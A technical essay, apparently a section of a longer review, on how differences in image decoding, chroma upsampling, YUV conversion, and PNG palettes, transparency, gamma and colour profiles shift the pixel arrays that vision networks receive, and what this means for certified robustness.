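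*SysNoise* tests a ResNet-50 by adding one change after another. Changing the decoder lowers accuracy by 0.98 points, and changing the resizing rule as well lowers it by a further 0.71. The total, 1.69, is exactly the drop caused by the worst resizing rule alone. The researchers conclude that different kinds of preprocessing noise overlap. A simpler explanation is that the decoding figure already included a change of resizing, and that the decoder contributed almost nothing.

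The object detectors in *SysNoise* were trained on images resized with Pillow's bilinear rule. Switching decoders lowered their mean average precision, the standard score for detection, by at most 0.04 points, while switching the resizing rule lowered it by up to 3.15. Detection is a different task, so this comparison is weaker evidence.

An experiment that decoded with DALI and resized with Pillow would separate the effect of decoding from that of resizing. Most of the software for it already exists, since the published code for generating the dataset in ModelTC's *ImageNet-S* (2021) has separate settings for the decoder and the resizing rule. Until someone runs that test, the losses of up to 1.98 points are best read as the effect of replacing DALI's whole pipeline. The evidence for an effect of decoding alone is the much smaller spread between Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg.

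### The contradictory FFmpeg result

One experiment conflicts with that small spread. Wang and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks, each on images from a different decoder, and tested each network on images from all three decoders. They also trained a fourth network with a decoder chosen at random at each training step.

| Training decoder | Tested on Pillow | Tested on OpenCV | Tested on FFmpeg |
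|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.43% | 76.43% | 75.31% |
| OpenCV | 76.51% | 76.51% | 75.37% |
| FFmpeg | 75.73% | 75.66% | 76.32% |
| Random mixture | 76.53% | 76.52% | 76.41% |

The network trained on images decoded with Pillow loses 1.12 percentage points of accuracy on images decoded with FFmpeg, or about 560 images out of 50,000. *SysNoise* reports an identical table, so it does not add a second measurement.

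In the same paper, a ResNet-50 almost certainly trained on Pillow's images lost no measurable accuracy when the decoder changed, although another Pillow-trained ResNet-50 lost more than a point on FFmpeg's images. Wang and colleagues had downloaded this ordinarily trained network as part of a set for studying adversarial training. It scored between 75.60% and 75.62% on all three decoders. It also did better with Pillow's bilinear resizing than with any of the other five resizing rules in the test, which suggests that it had learned from Pillow's images.

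Retraining alone doesn't explain a gap of this size. The standard recipe of Pillow decoding and Pillow bilinear resizing appears twice in the paper's training experiments, at 76.43% and 76.57%, a difference of 0.14 points. The FFmpeg images in the training experiment probably differed from those in the benchmark. FFmpeg has its own resizing and colour conversion code, with many options, and a different option in either place would be enough. Neither paper mentions the conflict.

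The FFmpeg-trained network fits this explanation, since it does best on FFmpeg's images and loses about 0.6 points on the others. Something in those images was consistent enough for a network to learn. But the name "FFmpeg" doesn't identify an input pipeline, so an engineer who wants to know the displacement has to compare arrays from the commands that the product runs.

### What adversarial training changed

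Adversarial training uses images that an attacker has altered to teach a network to give the same answer despite the changes. It might also help with decoder differences, which are small changes to the input too. Three papers tested this, and their results appear to conflict.

Wang and colleagues tested 14 adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. The standard deviation of accuracy across Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg was about 0.01 points without adversarial training and between 0.002 and 0.014 with it. They concluded that adversarial training doesn't make networks less sensitive to the choice of decoder, and that decoder noise must be a kind of change that distances such as L-infinity and L2 don't measure.

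Neither conclusion follows from the data. A standard deviation of 0.01 points is about six images, so there was nothing left to improve. Any difference between two arrays can be measured in the L-infinity and L2 norms, whatever caused it.

With DALI, the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored 0.6 points lower than with the other decoders, while the network trained to withstand L-infinity changes of 8/255 scored 1.7 points higher. Decoding differences of one or two levels per value should have little effect on a network trained against changes of up to eight, so the 1.7-point shift is further evidence that the DALI images differed in more than their decoding.

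In *SysNoise*, adversarial training increased the accuracy loss for about 80% of the types of system difference, and in some cases made the losses from decoding and resizing much worse. *SysNoise* measures loss as the drop in accuracy from the DALI configuration. By that measure, the 8/255 network in ImageNet-S also loses 1.7 points from decoding, even though its accuracy hardly varies between Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. The two papers' results can therefore seem to conflict even when the underlying behaviour is consistent.

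*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) reports the standard deviation of accuracy over all the combinations of decoders and resizing rules in ImageNet-S. Adversarial training increased it for convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, but reduced it from 0.65 to 0.39 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and from 0.62 to 0.41 for Mixer-B/16. Ordinary training with a recipe tuned for vision transformers did almost as well for ViT-B/16, reaching 0.41, and adding adversarial examples to that recipe reduced this only to 0.38. Resizing causes most of the variation in this combined measure, so it can't show how much of the improvement concerns decoding.

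### Training on several decoders

The random mixture in the table above gave the most even results. The mixed network's worst score was 76.41%, compared with 75.31% for the network trained only on Pillow's images, and it did no worse than that network on Pillow's images. Wang and colleagues choose a decoder at random at each training step, which requires no change to the network.

Mixed training helps accuracy when the serving decoder is unknown or likely to change. It doesn't move the centre of a certificate, so if a verifier starts from Pillow's array and the product runs on FFmpeg's, the two arrays are as far apart as before. Mixed training could help verification only if a network trained on both arrays keeps the same answer over a larger region around each. Nobody computed certified radii in these experiments, so this is untested.

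*Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* describes a related method for photographs from different phones. The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network with an extra penalty for differences between its internal features for Samsung and iPhone photographs of the same scene. An image counts as unstable if the network answers correctly for at least one phone and incorrectly for at least one other. Fine-tuning reduced the share of unstable images from 7.2% to 3.9%, or to 4.2% with only ten iPhone photographs per class.

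### One model on five phones

The same study contains the cleanest test of decoding alone. The researchers used a remote testing service to install an app on five Android phones, from Samsung, Huawei, Google, Sony and Xiaomi. On each phone, the app ran the same MobileNetV2 network on the same image files from Caltech101, a public collection of labelled pictures. No camera was involved, so any difference in the results had to arise inside the phones.

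The Samsung, Google and Sony phones gave identical predictions and confidence scores. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones also matched each other, but their results differed from those of the other three. The predictions were unstable for 0.64% of the images.

To find the cause, the researchers computed a hash of each decoded image, a short fingerprint that changes if any pixel changes. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones produced different hashes from the rest. The Samsung, Google and Sony phones agreed completely, although they had three different processors. When the researchers repeated the test with PNG files, which hold exact pixel values, the instability disappeared. They concluded that the phones' operating systems decoded JPEG differently and that the processors had no detectable effect.

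The phone test counts only cases where one answer was right and another wrong, so the 0.64% excludes images that received two different wrong answers. The researchers don't give the number of images, which makes the precision of the figure hard to judge.

For a certificate, the hashes matter more than the 0.64% because they show that a developer who ships one app with one network file can have at least two serving pipelines, depending on the phone's manufacturer. A certificate centred on the Samsung phone's array applies to the Huawei phone only with its remaining radius. If the developer certifies on a desktop computer, that pipeline may match neither group of phones.

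Decoding also contributed little instability compared with earlier steps. When the five phones photographed the same pictures on a computer screen, between 14% and 17% of images were unstable. Saving the same raw photographs as JPEG at quality levels of 100, 85 and 50 made 7.6% of them unstable, although accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%. A service that recompresses uploads before classifying them will therefore often introduce a larger shift than one that only changes its decoder.

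### Files that some decoders refuse

Speed is the usual reason to change a decoder. NVIDIA's *nvImageCodec with PyTorch DataLoader integration* states that standard PyTorch pipelines decode images on the CPU with Pillow, often too slowly to keep a GPU busy, and proposes decoding whole batches on the GPU instead. Iglovikov and Kosarevsky (2026), in *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders*, compared twelve Python decoders on four types of cloud CPU. The fastest was only 9% faster than Pillow on large camera originals. On a mixture that included smaller copies from social media services, simplejpeg, imagecodecs and turbojpeg ran about 1.4 times as fast as Pillow.

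The study measured speed and did not compare pixels. The researchers had every decoder return an array of 8-bit values in red, green, blue order, but the values themselves could still differ. Several of the twelve packages use libjpeg-turbo, which makes them more likely to agree, though each can choose its own settings, so agreement isn't guaranteed.

The decoders differed in which files they could read. The researchers' collection included 276 WhatsApp copies with an empty entry where the file should define a Huffman table. One decoder, ajpegli, failed on all 276, and the other eleven read them all. To keep the speed comparison fair, the researchers removed these files from the timing test, leaving 1,668 of the 1,944 images.

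Iglovikov and Kosarevsky also tried one valid JPEG with four colour components instead of three, which usually represent printing inks. Only OpenCV, Pillow and simplejpeg returned an RGB array. The other nine decoders, including torchvision, imageio and scikit-image, failed the check. A single file can't show how common the problem is, and Iglovikov and Kosarevsky warn against using their small test to rank reliability. The three decoders that passed could still produce different colours, because converting inks to RGB requires choosing a formula.

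When a decoder refuses a file, there is no served array, so there is no displacement to compute and nothing for the certificate to cover. The product may then reject the image, or catch the error and pass the file to a second decoder. If a product used ajpegli with Pillow as the fallback, ordinary photographs would go through one pipeline and these WhatsApp copies through another. A displacement measured on the photographs could not then be used to estimate the displacement on the copies.

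## Colour stored at lower resolution: chroma upsampling and YUV conversion

People see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour, so JPEG and most video formats save space by keeping a brightness value for every pixel but fewer colour values. The decoder fills in the missing ones. Decoders do this differently, and at the edge of a coloured object their results can be tens of levels apart, far more than rounding in the inverse cosine transform usually causes.

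### How much colour a file keeps

Chroma refers to the two colour-difference values, Cb and Cr, and its resolution is described with three numbers. A 4:4:4 file has a Cb and a Cr for every pixel. A 4:2:2 file has half as many in each row, so two neighbouring pixels share one pair. A 4:2:0 file also halves the number of chroma rows, so each 2 × 2 square of pixels shares one pair.

*JPEG Chroma Upsampling* (Tao, 2024) calculates the saving for an 800 × 600 picture. The picture takes 1,440,000 values in RGB and 720,000 in 4:2:0, before any other compression. The 4:2:0 total is 480,000 values for brightness and 120,000 each for Cb and Cr.

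The RGB conversion formulas need a Cb and a Cr value at every pixel, so the decoder must first enlarge the two small planes. This step is called chroma upsampling, and the JPEG standard does not prescribe a method for it.

### Copying and filtering

The simplest method, called a box filter, copies each stored value to every pixel that shares it. The main alternative is a triangle filter, known in libjpeg-turbo as "fancy upsampling", which gives each pixel three quarters of the nearest stored value and one quarter of the next nearest. For 4:2:0 files it does this both horizontally and vertically, so each pixel combines four stored values with weights of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16.

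As an example, four pixels in a row span the border between a grey area and a red one. All four have a brightness Y of 100 and a neutral Cb of 128. The file stores two Cr values for them, 128 for the grey pair and 208 for the red pair. The areas on either side are uniform.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cr, copied | 128 | 128 | 208 | 208 |
| Cr, filtered | 128 | 148 | 188 | 208 |
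| Red, copied | 100 | 100 | 212 | 212 |
| Red, filtered | 100 | 128 | 184 | 212 |
| Green, copied | 100 | 100 | 43 | 43 |
| Green, filtered | 100 | 86 | 57 | 43 |

The two methods differ by 20 levels of Cr at the middle pixels. Conversion to RGB multiplies that by 1.402 for red and 0.714 for green, so red moves by 28 levels and green by 14, while blue stays the same. The change in red is 3.5 times a radius of 8/255, so a certificate of that radius centred on one array does not cover the other.

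The border does not have to be this strong. If c is the nearest stored value and n the next nearest, the filter differs from copying by

(3c + n)/4 − c = (n − c)/4,

a quarter of the step between them. A step of about 23 levels in Cr is enough to move red by 8 levels, and a step of about 18 in Cb does the same to blue. Corners are worse, because three of the four stored values can differ from the nearest one. If the nearest is 208 and the other three are 128, the filter gives 173 where copying gives 208, and red falls by 49 levels.

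### A tiny average and a large maximum

Where neighbouring colour values are equal, the filter returns the same value as copying, so the displacement is zero. Only colour edges move.

Suppose a 224 × 224 picture is uniform except for one vertical border like the one above, running from top to bottom. The two methods disagree at 448 of its 50,176 pixels, under 1%. The average change over all 150,528 values is only an eighth of a level, but the L-infinity displacement is still 28/255, and the L2 displacement is 2.6, which exceeds a certified radius of 2.

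Inspecting the images by eye doesn't help much either. Tao compared the two methods on three pictures and found the difference very hard to notice at normal size. At 16 times magnification he could see blockier colour in the copied versions, though in one excerpt it was still hard to spot. He warns that three images are a very small test and that his judgement is subjective. The difficulty is to be expected, since the formats discard colour detail because people tend not to miss it.

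Most pipelines shrink the picture after decoding, which removes part of the displacement. In the example, the filter raises Cr by 20 on one side of the border and lowers it by 20 on the other. Averaging the two middle pixels cancels the difference, while averaging pixels 1 and 2 leaves a difference of 10 in Cr, or 14 levels of red. Averaging blocks of ten pixels, with a block boundary on the border, leaves about 3 levels, which is still three times the 1/255 radius common for larger images. Large camera photographs therefore lose most of the displacement when shrunk to 224 × 224, while pictures that start near that size keep much of it.

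Some decoders can shrink an image while decoding it. TensorFlow's JPEG function can do this by factors of 2, 4 and 8, which is much faster than resizing afterwards. At half size, the colour planes of a 4:2:0 file already have the resolution of the output, so a decoder can use them as they are. In the example, it would then give Cr values of 128 and 208, while full decoding with the triangle filter followed by averaging in pairs gives 138 and 198. Shrinking during decoding can therefore change the colours at edges too.

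An attacker who controls the file can make the disagreement cover the whole picture. Suppose the attacker raises and lowers the stored Cr values of a flat area by 20 in a checkerboard pattern. Copying passes on the full 20 and moves red by 28 levels. The triangle filter averages each value with three neighbours, two of which changed in the opposite direction, so it passes on only (9 − 3 − 3 + 1)/16, or a quarter, and moves red by 7. If the verification code filters and the serving code copies, an altered file can stay inside an 8/255 region around the verified array while red in the served array moves by 28 levels.

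### Where the colour samples sit

The triangle filter assumes a position for each colour sample, which engineers call its siting. In *jdsample.c*, the upsampling code of the original libjpeg library, Lane places each colour sample midway between the two pixels that share it. The pixel centres then fall a quarter and three quarters of the way from one sample to the next, which gives the weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

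Video often instead follows the television standard CCIR 601 (now BT.601), which places each sample on the left pixel of its pair. Linear interpolation then gives the left pixel the sample itself and the right pixel the average of two samples. The example row becomes 128, 168, 208, 208, compared with 128, 148, 188, 208 under the midway assumption. Two programs that both interpolate linearly can therefore differ by 28 levels of red at the middle pixels. Lane's library has a setting for CCIR 601 siting but stops with an error if a program requests it.

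Rounding adds a much smaller difference. When the weighted average ends in exactly one half, Lane's code rounds up at one pixel and down at the next, because always rounding up would make the Cb and Cr values slightly too high on average. Another implementation that uses the same weights but simpler rounding can be one level off in Cb or Cr. This difference is avoidable, since Tao reports that Wuffs, a separate decoding library, reproduces libjpeg-turbo's output exactly.

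Copying also allows a shortcut called merged upsampling. Pixels that share Cb and Cr share the colour part of the conversion, so the decoder can compute 1.402 × 80 ≈ 112 once and add it to the brightness of each pixel in the group. Lane and Vollbeding explain in *jdmerge.c* that the shortcut works only when the decoder upsamples by copying. libjpeg-turbo uses it when a programmer turns off fancy upsampling. The resulting pixels should match those from copying and converting separately, but they differ from the filtered ones.

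Turning the filter off saves memory as well as time. The triangle filter has to store at least the previous row of samples, while a decoder that copies samples can output each value as it arrives.

### Which method is the default

| Software | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| libjpeg-turbo | do_fancy_upsampling | on |
| TensorFlow's JPEG function | fancy_upscaling | on |
| nvJPEG | NVJPEG_FLAGS_UPSAMPLING_WITH_INTERPOLATION | off |
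| DALI, decoding on the GPU | jpeg_fancy_upsampling | off |

The documentation for *nvJPEG*, NVIDIA's GPU decoder, lists chroma interpolation as an option that the programmer must request. It does not name the default method, which is probably to copy chroma samples.

DALI's "cpu" mode decodes JPEG files with libjpeg-turbo and its "mixed" mode uses nvJPEG, according to NVIDIA's documentation for one version. NVIDIA says the jpeg_fancy_upsampling option makes the mixed mode upsample chroma the way the cpu mode does. With the option off, moving a DALI pipeline from the CPU to the GPU changes the upsampling. NVIDIA's later documentation deprecates this version of the function in favour of a renamed one, but still lists the option as off by default.

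A team that trains with DALI on a GPU and certifies with Pillow, which normally decodes through libjpeg-turbo, will therefore tend to upsample chroma by copying in training and by filtering in certification. Resizing seems to explain most of the accuracy gap between DALI and the other decoders, and chroma upsampling may explain the rest, if DALI had the same default when those experiments ran.

### Frames from cameras and video

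Video engineers call brightness and the two colour differences YUV, where U corresponds to Cb and V to Cr. Hardware often delivers frames in a YUV format called NV12, which stores a full-size plane of Y values followed by a plane of alternating U and V values at half resolution in both directions. A 224 × 224 frame takes 75,264 bytes in NV12 and 150,528 in RGB. *SysNoise* lists Microsoft's DirectX Video Acceleration and Huawei's Ascend 310 chip among the systems that use NV12. nvJPEG can also produce it from 4:2:0 files.

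Training code usually starts from RGB, so whoever writes the serving code has to convert NV12 to RGB and choose an upsampling method, a chroma siting, a range and a set of conversion coefficients.

The hardware may also discard colour detail that the file contains. In *Support beyond YUV420 for NvJPEGDecoder/JPEG Decoder*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of its Jetson computers for robots and cameras took the documentation to mean that the hardware reduces even 4:4:4 files to 4:2:0. A respondent confirmed that 4:2:0 is the default output and pointed to a code sample for changing it. If Cr in a 4:4:4 file alternated between 128 and 208 in one-pixel vertical stripes, averaging neighbouring columns in pairs would make it 168 everywhere, an error of 40 levels in Cr and 56 in red at every pixel.

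#### Full and limited range

JPEG files use the full range of 8-bit brightness, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Much video uses a limited range, from 16 to 235. The limited-range formula for red in the appendix to *SysNoise*, shortened to three decimals, is

R = 1.164 (Y − 16) + 1.596 (V − 128).

The factor 1.164 is 255/219, which stretches the limited range to the full range. If the serving code treats a limited-range frame as full range, it skips this stretch, so white becomes 235 instead of 255 and black becomes 16 instead of 0. Greys near 113 barely change, so an image with both dark and bright areas can keep almost the same average brightness.

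A shift of 20 levels is 2.5 times an 8/255 radius. Unlike the upsampling difference, it affects flat areas, so its L2 norm is also very large. For an all-white 224 × 224 image the norm is about 30, while an L2 radius of 2 is considered large.

The opposite mistake stretches a frame that already uses the full range. Every grey at or above 235 becomes 255 and every grey at or below 16 becomes 0, and no later step can restore the lost differences.

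#### BT.601 and BT.709

The conversion coefficients depend on how much red, green and blue each contribute to brightness. If K is the share of red, the formula for red is

R = Y + 2 (1 − K)(Cr − 128).

BT.601, the standard for standard-definition television, sets K to 0.299, which gives the factor 1.402 that JPEG files also use. BT.709, the standard for high definition, sets K to 0.2126, which gives 1.575. When Cr − 128 = 80, the conversion adds 112 levels of red under BT.601 and 126 under BT.709, a difference of 14.

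Green changes more than red, by about 20 levels for the same pixel, because its factor for Cr is −0.714 under BT.601 and −0.468 under BT.709. With a brightness of 100 and neutral Cb, BT.601 gives (212, 43, 100) and BT.709 gives (226, 63, 100). Neutral greys don't change, so a test on a black-and-white chart would miss the mistake. A red object of this colour covering 1% of a 224 × 224 image would produce an L2 displacement of about 2.1.

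A product that switches from a standard-definition to a high-definition camera may need different YUV conversion coefficients, even though the rest of its code still runs without errors.

#### Rounding in the conversion

Even with the correct formula, rounding introduces small errors. *SysNoise* gives its formulas both with decimal coefficients and in a whole-number approximation, in which 1.164 becomes 298/256 and 1.596 becomes 409/256. For a limited-range pixel with Y = 100 and V = 208, the decimal version gives a red value of 225 and the whole-number version gives 226.

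Converting from RGB to YUV and back also loses some precision, even at full colour resolution. The RGB pixel (200, 120, 40) becomes Y = 132, U = 81 and V = 169 after rounding, and converts back to (201, 120, 40).

A network that takes brightness and colour planes directly would avoid the conversion to RGB, but only if every pipeline delivers the same planes. nvJPEG can return a file's planes without converting them. When a programmer asks DALI for YCbCr, it decodes to RGB and then converts back according to BT.601, which adds upsampling, rounding and clipping that nvJPEG's direct output avoids.

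### What the accuracy tests found

*SysNoise* measured how much accuracy ImageNet classification networks lost when their test images were decoded to RGB, then converted to YUV and back with Huawei's Ascend software.

| Networks | Loss in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 20 convolutional networks | 0.05 to 0.26 |
| ViT-Tiny, ViT-Small, ViT-Base | 0.46, 0.80, 0.93 |
| Swin-Tiny, Swin-Small, Swin-Base | 1.21, 1.00, 0.97 |

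All six vision transformers lost more accuracy than any convolutional network. On 50,000 test images, the losses ranged from about 25 images for the least affected network to about 600 for Swin-Tiny. The Swin networks also lost more from the colour round trip than from the average change of decoder or resizing rule, although convolutional networks lost far more from those changes. The researchers do not explain why transformers are more sensitive. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the loss grew with size for ViT but shrank slightly for Swin. These results date from 2023 and cover networks of that period.

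The round trip probably tested several things at once. The researchers' difference images often show changes at the edges and corners of objects, in all three colour channels. Rounding alone would scatter changes of about one level over the whole picture, so the pattern suggests that the conversion also reduced the colour resolution. According to the paper, hardware usually supports 4:2:0 rather than 4:4:4.

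The test is less likely to have included a wrong range or wrong coefficients, because software that converts in both directions would normally use matching formulas. The small losses for convolutional networks are therefore not evidence that these networks tolerate a mistake that shifts white by 20 levels.

The researchers also tried TENT, which keeps adjusting a network during use to make its predictions more confident. It reduced the colour loss for ViT-Tiny from 0.46 to 0.28 points, but raised it from 0.97 to 2.68 for Swin-Base and from 0.09 to 3.78 for ResNet-50. TENT is also a poor fit for verified systems because it changes the network after the proof.

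### Why accuracy barely moves

Some pixels can shift by 28 levels with a loss of only a tenth of a point, because changing a few edges is very different from the worst case that a certificate covers. Suppose a linear classifier's winning margin is a weighted sum of the 150,528 input values, with every weight equal to w or −w. An attacker who moves every value by 8 levels in the worst direction can reduce the margin by 8 × 150,528 × w, or about 1.2 million w.

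At the full-height colour border from the earlier example, 448 pixels change by 28 levels in red and 14 in green. Even if every change reduced the margin, the total reduction would be 18,816 w, 1/64 of the attacker's. Many would cancel, because the two sides of the border move in opposite directions. A classifier with a certificate of 8/255 would easily keep its answer, although the certificate doesn't cover the displaced array. Real networks are not linear, and some respond strongly to edges, which may partly explain why the losses vary so much between families.

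The linear example also suggests how much more margin a new proof might need. Extending the radius to 36/255 for every value, enough to cover both the displacement and an attacker's 8 levels, would require 4.5 times the margin needed for the 8 levels alone. Allowing the extra 28 and 14 levels only at the 448 border pixels would require less than 2% more margin than the 8 levels alone.

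## PNG, colour profiles and other data a decoder may ignore

PNG compression is lossless, so a decoder gets back exactly the pixel values the encoder stored. In the phone study, replacing JPEG files with PNG removed the differences between phones. Two programs can still produce very different arrays from one PNG file, because the file can also hold a palette, an opacity value for each pixel, colour space information or the picture's orientation, and a program may use or ignore this data.

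### What lossless means

*Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025), the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, distinguishes the "reference image" from the "delivered image". The reference image is the array of red, green, blue and sometimes opacity values that a decoder can always recover exactly. The delivered image is what the decoder passes to other software, and the standard does not set its format. The lossless guarantee therefore does not extend to the array that a network receives.

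A PNG file consists of labelled blocks called chunks. Every decoder must understand the critical chunks, which hold the image size, the palette and the compressed pixels. Ancillary chunks hold the colour description, the orientation and some kinds of transparency. A decoder may skip these, so two decoders can both conform to the standard and produce different arrays from the same file.

The third edition also covers animated PNG. An animated file holds one static image and a series of frames, and the static image may not be the first frame. A program that doesn't support animation returns the static image, while one that loads the first frame may return a different picture.

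### Palettes

An image with at most 256 colours can store them in a list, called a palette, along with one index per pixel. If a programmer turns such a file into an array without first converting it to RGB, Pillow returns the indices instead of the colours. OpenCV's default mode looks up the colours and returns three channels.

If palette entry 0 is white and entry 1 is black, the indices for a white page with black text form an array of zeros and ones. Used as pixel values, they give an almost black image. Copying this single plane three times for a network that expects colour raises no error, but most values are 255 levels too low. The indices also have no fixed meaning, because the standard lets an encoder reorder the palette.

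By default, PyTorch's and TensorFlow's PNG decoders keep the file's number of channels, which is one for grey, three for colour and four for colour with opacity. A mismatch usually raises an error because the network's first layer expects three channels. Keeping only the first three channels of a four-channel image avoids the error but discards the opacity.

### Sixteen-bit values

PNG allows 16 bits per value, from 0 to 65,535, and medical and scientific images often use them. A pipeline built for 8-bit images has to shrink these numbers. Adler and colleagues give an accurate formula,

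output = floor(input × 255 / 65,535 + 0.5),

and a faster alternative, which drops the low byte and so divides by 256 and rounds down. The 16-bit value 255 gives 1 by the formula and 0 by the shortcut.

A 16-bit input can be written as 256h + l, where h is the high byte and l is the low byte. Dropping the low byte gives h, while the accurate formula rounds h + (l − h)/257. The two results differ by exactly one level when l and h differ by at least 129, and agree otherwise. They differ for 16,256 of the 65,536 possible inputs, about a quarter. The L-infinity displacement is therefore at most 1/255. If a 224 × 224 colour image used all 16-bit values equally often, the L2 displacement would be about 0.76, which is more than a radius of 0.5.

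The accurate formula for converting 16-bit samples to 8 bits can return the wrong value if an encoder made the 16-bit data from 8-bit data by filling the low byte with zeros. For example, an original value of 200 is stored as 51,200. Dropping the low byte returns 200, while the formula returns 199. The standard provides a chunk that records how many bits were originally significant, but a decoder may ignore it.

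When a programmer asks for 8-bit output from a 16-bit PNG, TensorFlow drops the low byte of each value. Pillow does the same for colour files, but some versions read 16-bit greyscale files as 32-bit integers and clip the values when converting to 8 bits. This causes a much larger error, because every value above 255 becomes white. A dark grey of 8,192, for example, becomes 255 instead of 32.

Since version 0.21, torchvision returns 16-bit values unchanged, and PyTorch recommends a function that rescales them. In the older version documented by Docs.rs' *opencv 0.22.0*, OpenCV converts them to 8 bits unless the programmer sets a flag. Code written for 8-bit images that divides by 255 would turn torchvision's 16-bit output into numbers as high as 257, where the network expects at most 1.

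### Transparency

The fourth channel of a PNG, called alpha, gives each pixel's opacity from fully transparent to fully opaque. To show the picture, a program blends it with a background:

output = alpha × foreground + (1 − alpha) × background.

A PNG file can include a chunk with a suggested background colour, but software with its own background, such as a web browser, should ignore it. Adler and colleagues propose a medium grey, such as level 153, for software with no other information.

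They also specify that the blending should use light intensity, because stored pixel values are not proportional to light. Level 128 stands for only about a fifth of the light of level 255. Many programs skip this and blend the stored numbers directly. For a pixel with a stored value of 200 and an opacity of 60%, the choices give these results:

| Treatment | Black background | Grey background (153) | White background |
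|---|---|---|---|
| Blend the stored numbers | 120 | 181 | 222 |
| Blend light intensity | 159 | 183 | 224 |
| Drop the alpha channel | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Dropping the alpha channel instead of blending onto black can change a pixel value by 80 levels, ten times a perturbation radius of 8/255. Two programs that both blend onto black can still differ by 39 levels.

Fully transparent pixels are the extreme case, since their stored colour is never displayed and can be anything. Many logos consist of black shapes on a transparent area whose hidden colour is also black. Blending such a logo onto white keeps it readable, but dropping the alpha channel produces a solid black image, so the network receives no trace of the shape.

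OpenCV's colour mode strips the alpha channel, according to *Loads an image from a file*, the documentation for a MATLAB version of its image-loading function. Pillow's ordinary conversion to RGB also drops it. Transparency therefore usually doesn't invalidate a certificate centred on a Pillow array when the decoder changes to OpenCV. A mismatch is more likely to come from software outside the usual vision libraries. For example, a website that saves every upload as JPEG has to remove alpha, because JPEG cannot store it. If the website blends the image onto white, the network receives a different picture from the one the verifier used.

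### When a person and a network see different pictures

Two libraries can decode a file identically and still both differ from what the screen shows. In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) studied models that ignore the alpha channel. A person sees the image blended with its background, while the network receives only the stored colours. An attacker can make these two different images in one file and choose the network's wrong answer in advance. The attack is "no-box", meaning it requires no access to the model and no test queries. The University of Texas at San Antonio, where both researchers worked, presented the finding as a widespread oversight in image recognition platforms (UTSA, 2024).

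*Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the idea to object detection in video and reports a 100% success rate for the earlier attack. That rate is less surprising given that the network probably classifies the picture it receives correctly, whereas most adversarial attacks have to trick a network with changes that a person hardly notices.

A robustness certificate gives no protection in this case, even without any displacement, because the attacker chose the whole array. The assumption that the array shows what a person would see in the file is false.

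### Gamma

The relation between stored values and light is roughly a power law, and engineers call its exponent gamma. A PNG chunk can record it. With file gamma g and a display exponent of 2.2, the program that shows the picture raises each value, scaled to run from 0 to 1, to the power

1 / (g × 2.2).

The usual file gamma is 1/2.2, which makes the power 1 and leaves the pixel values unchanged. A file prepared for an older Macintosh screen might have a gamma of 1/1.8, which makes the power 0.82 and changes a stored 128 to 145. Simulation software sometimes stores values directly proportional to light, with a gamma of 1. Applying gamma to such a file changes a stored 100 to 167.

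Vision libraries mostly skip gamma correction and pass on the stored values. If the verification code skips it but the serving code runs in a program that applies it, pixel values will differ across the whole image, except where pixels are fully black or fully white.

### What a colour profile is

RGB values such as (200, 100, 50) don't determine a colour by themselves, because they give the strengths of red, green and blue lights, and different standards use different lights. A colour profile describes how to convert a file's RGB values to colours in a system that doesn't depend on any device. The simplest kind uses a curve to turn each stored value into an amount of light and a 3 × 3 matrix to combine the three amounts. The International Color Consortium (ICC) defines the common format.

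A decoder that ignores a colour profile returns the stored numbers unchanged. Applying the profile means computing the physical colour and then finding the numbers for that colour in another RGB system, usually sRGB, the standard for screens and the web. This changes the array, but the picture looks the same on a properly managed display.

PNG has four ways to describe colours, and the standard ranks them:

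| Priority | Chunk | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cICP | Four code numbers, including one for the colour system |
| 2 | iCCP | An embedded ICC profile |
| 3 | sRGB | A statement that the values are sRGB |
| 4 | cHRM and gAMA | The three lights, the white point and gamma |

A decoder should use the highest-ranked chunk that it understands. Older decoders don't understand all of them, so Adler and colleagues encourage encoders that write an ICC profile to add an approximate version in the two chunks of priority 4. One file can then give three slightly or very different arrays, depending on whether a program applies the profile, applies the approximation or ignores both. The set of chunks is still growing, as W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) specification* has a fourth edition in draft.

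The cICP chunk can mark an image as narrow range, the PNG standard's name for the limited range of video. A decoder that ignores this mark produces the same 20-level error.

Adler and colleagues expect programs without colour support to ignore all four. Pillow keeps the profile beside the pixels and applies it only on request. OpenCV returns ICC and cICP data as separate metadata through special versions of its loading functions. PyTorch's PNG decoder has settings for the number of channels and for orientation, but none for colour. OpenCV's notes, which the robotics library WPILib also includes, describe one exception. The optional readers built into macOS manage colour themselves and so return different pixel values. The same OpenCV call can therefore give different arrays on a developer's Mac and on a Linux server.

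### One colour in Display P3

Display P3 is a colour space for modern screens. It has the same blue primary, white point and tone curve as sRGB, but its red and green primaries are more saturated. iPhones have saved photographs in it since 2016.

Take a P3 pixel with the values (200, 100, 50). The conversion to sRGB has three steps.

First, the tone curve converts each value v to an amount of light, which is ((v + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4 for v between 0.04045 and 1. This gives 0.578 for red, 0.127 for green and 0.032 for blue.

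Second, the matrix changes the lights:

R = 1.2249 × 0.578 − 0.2249 × 0.127 = 0.679

G = −0.0421 × 0.578 + 1.0421 × 0.127 = 0.109

B = −0.0196 × 0.578 − 0.0786 × 0.127 + 1.0983 × 0.032 = 0.014.

Third, the inverse of the tone curve turns these amounts back into levels, (215, 93, 31). Red rose by 15 levels, while green fell by 7 and blue by 19. The blue change is 2.4 times an 8/255 radius. If an object of this colour covers 1% of a 224 × 224 image, the L2 displacement is about 2.2.

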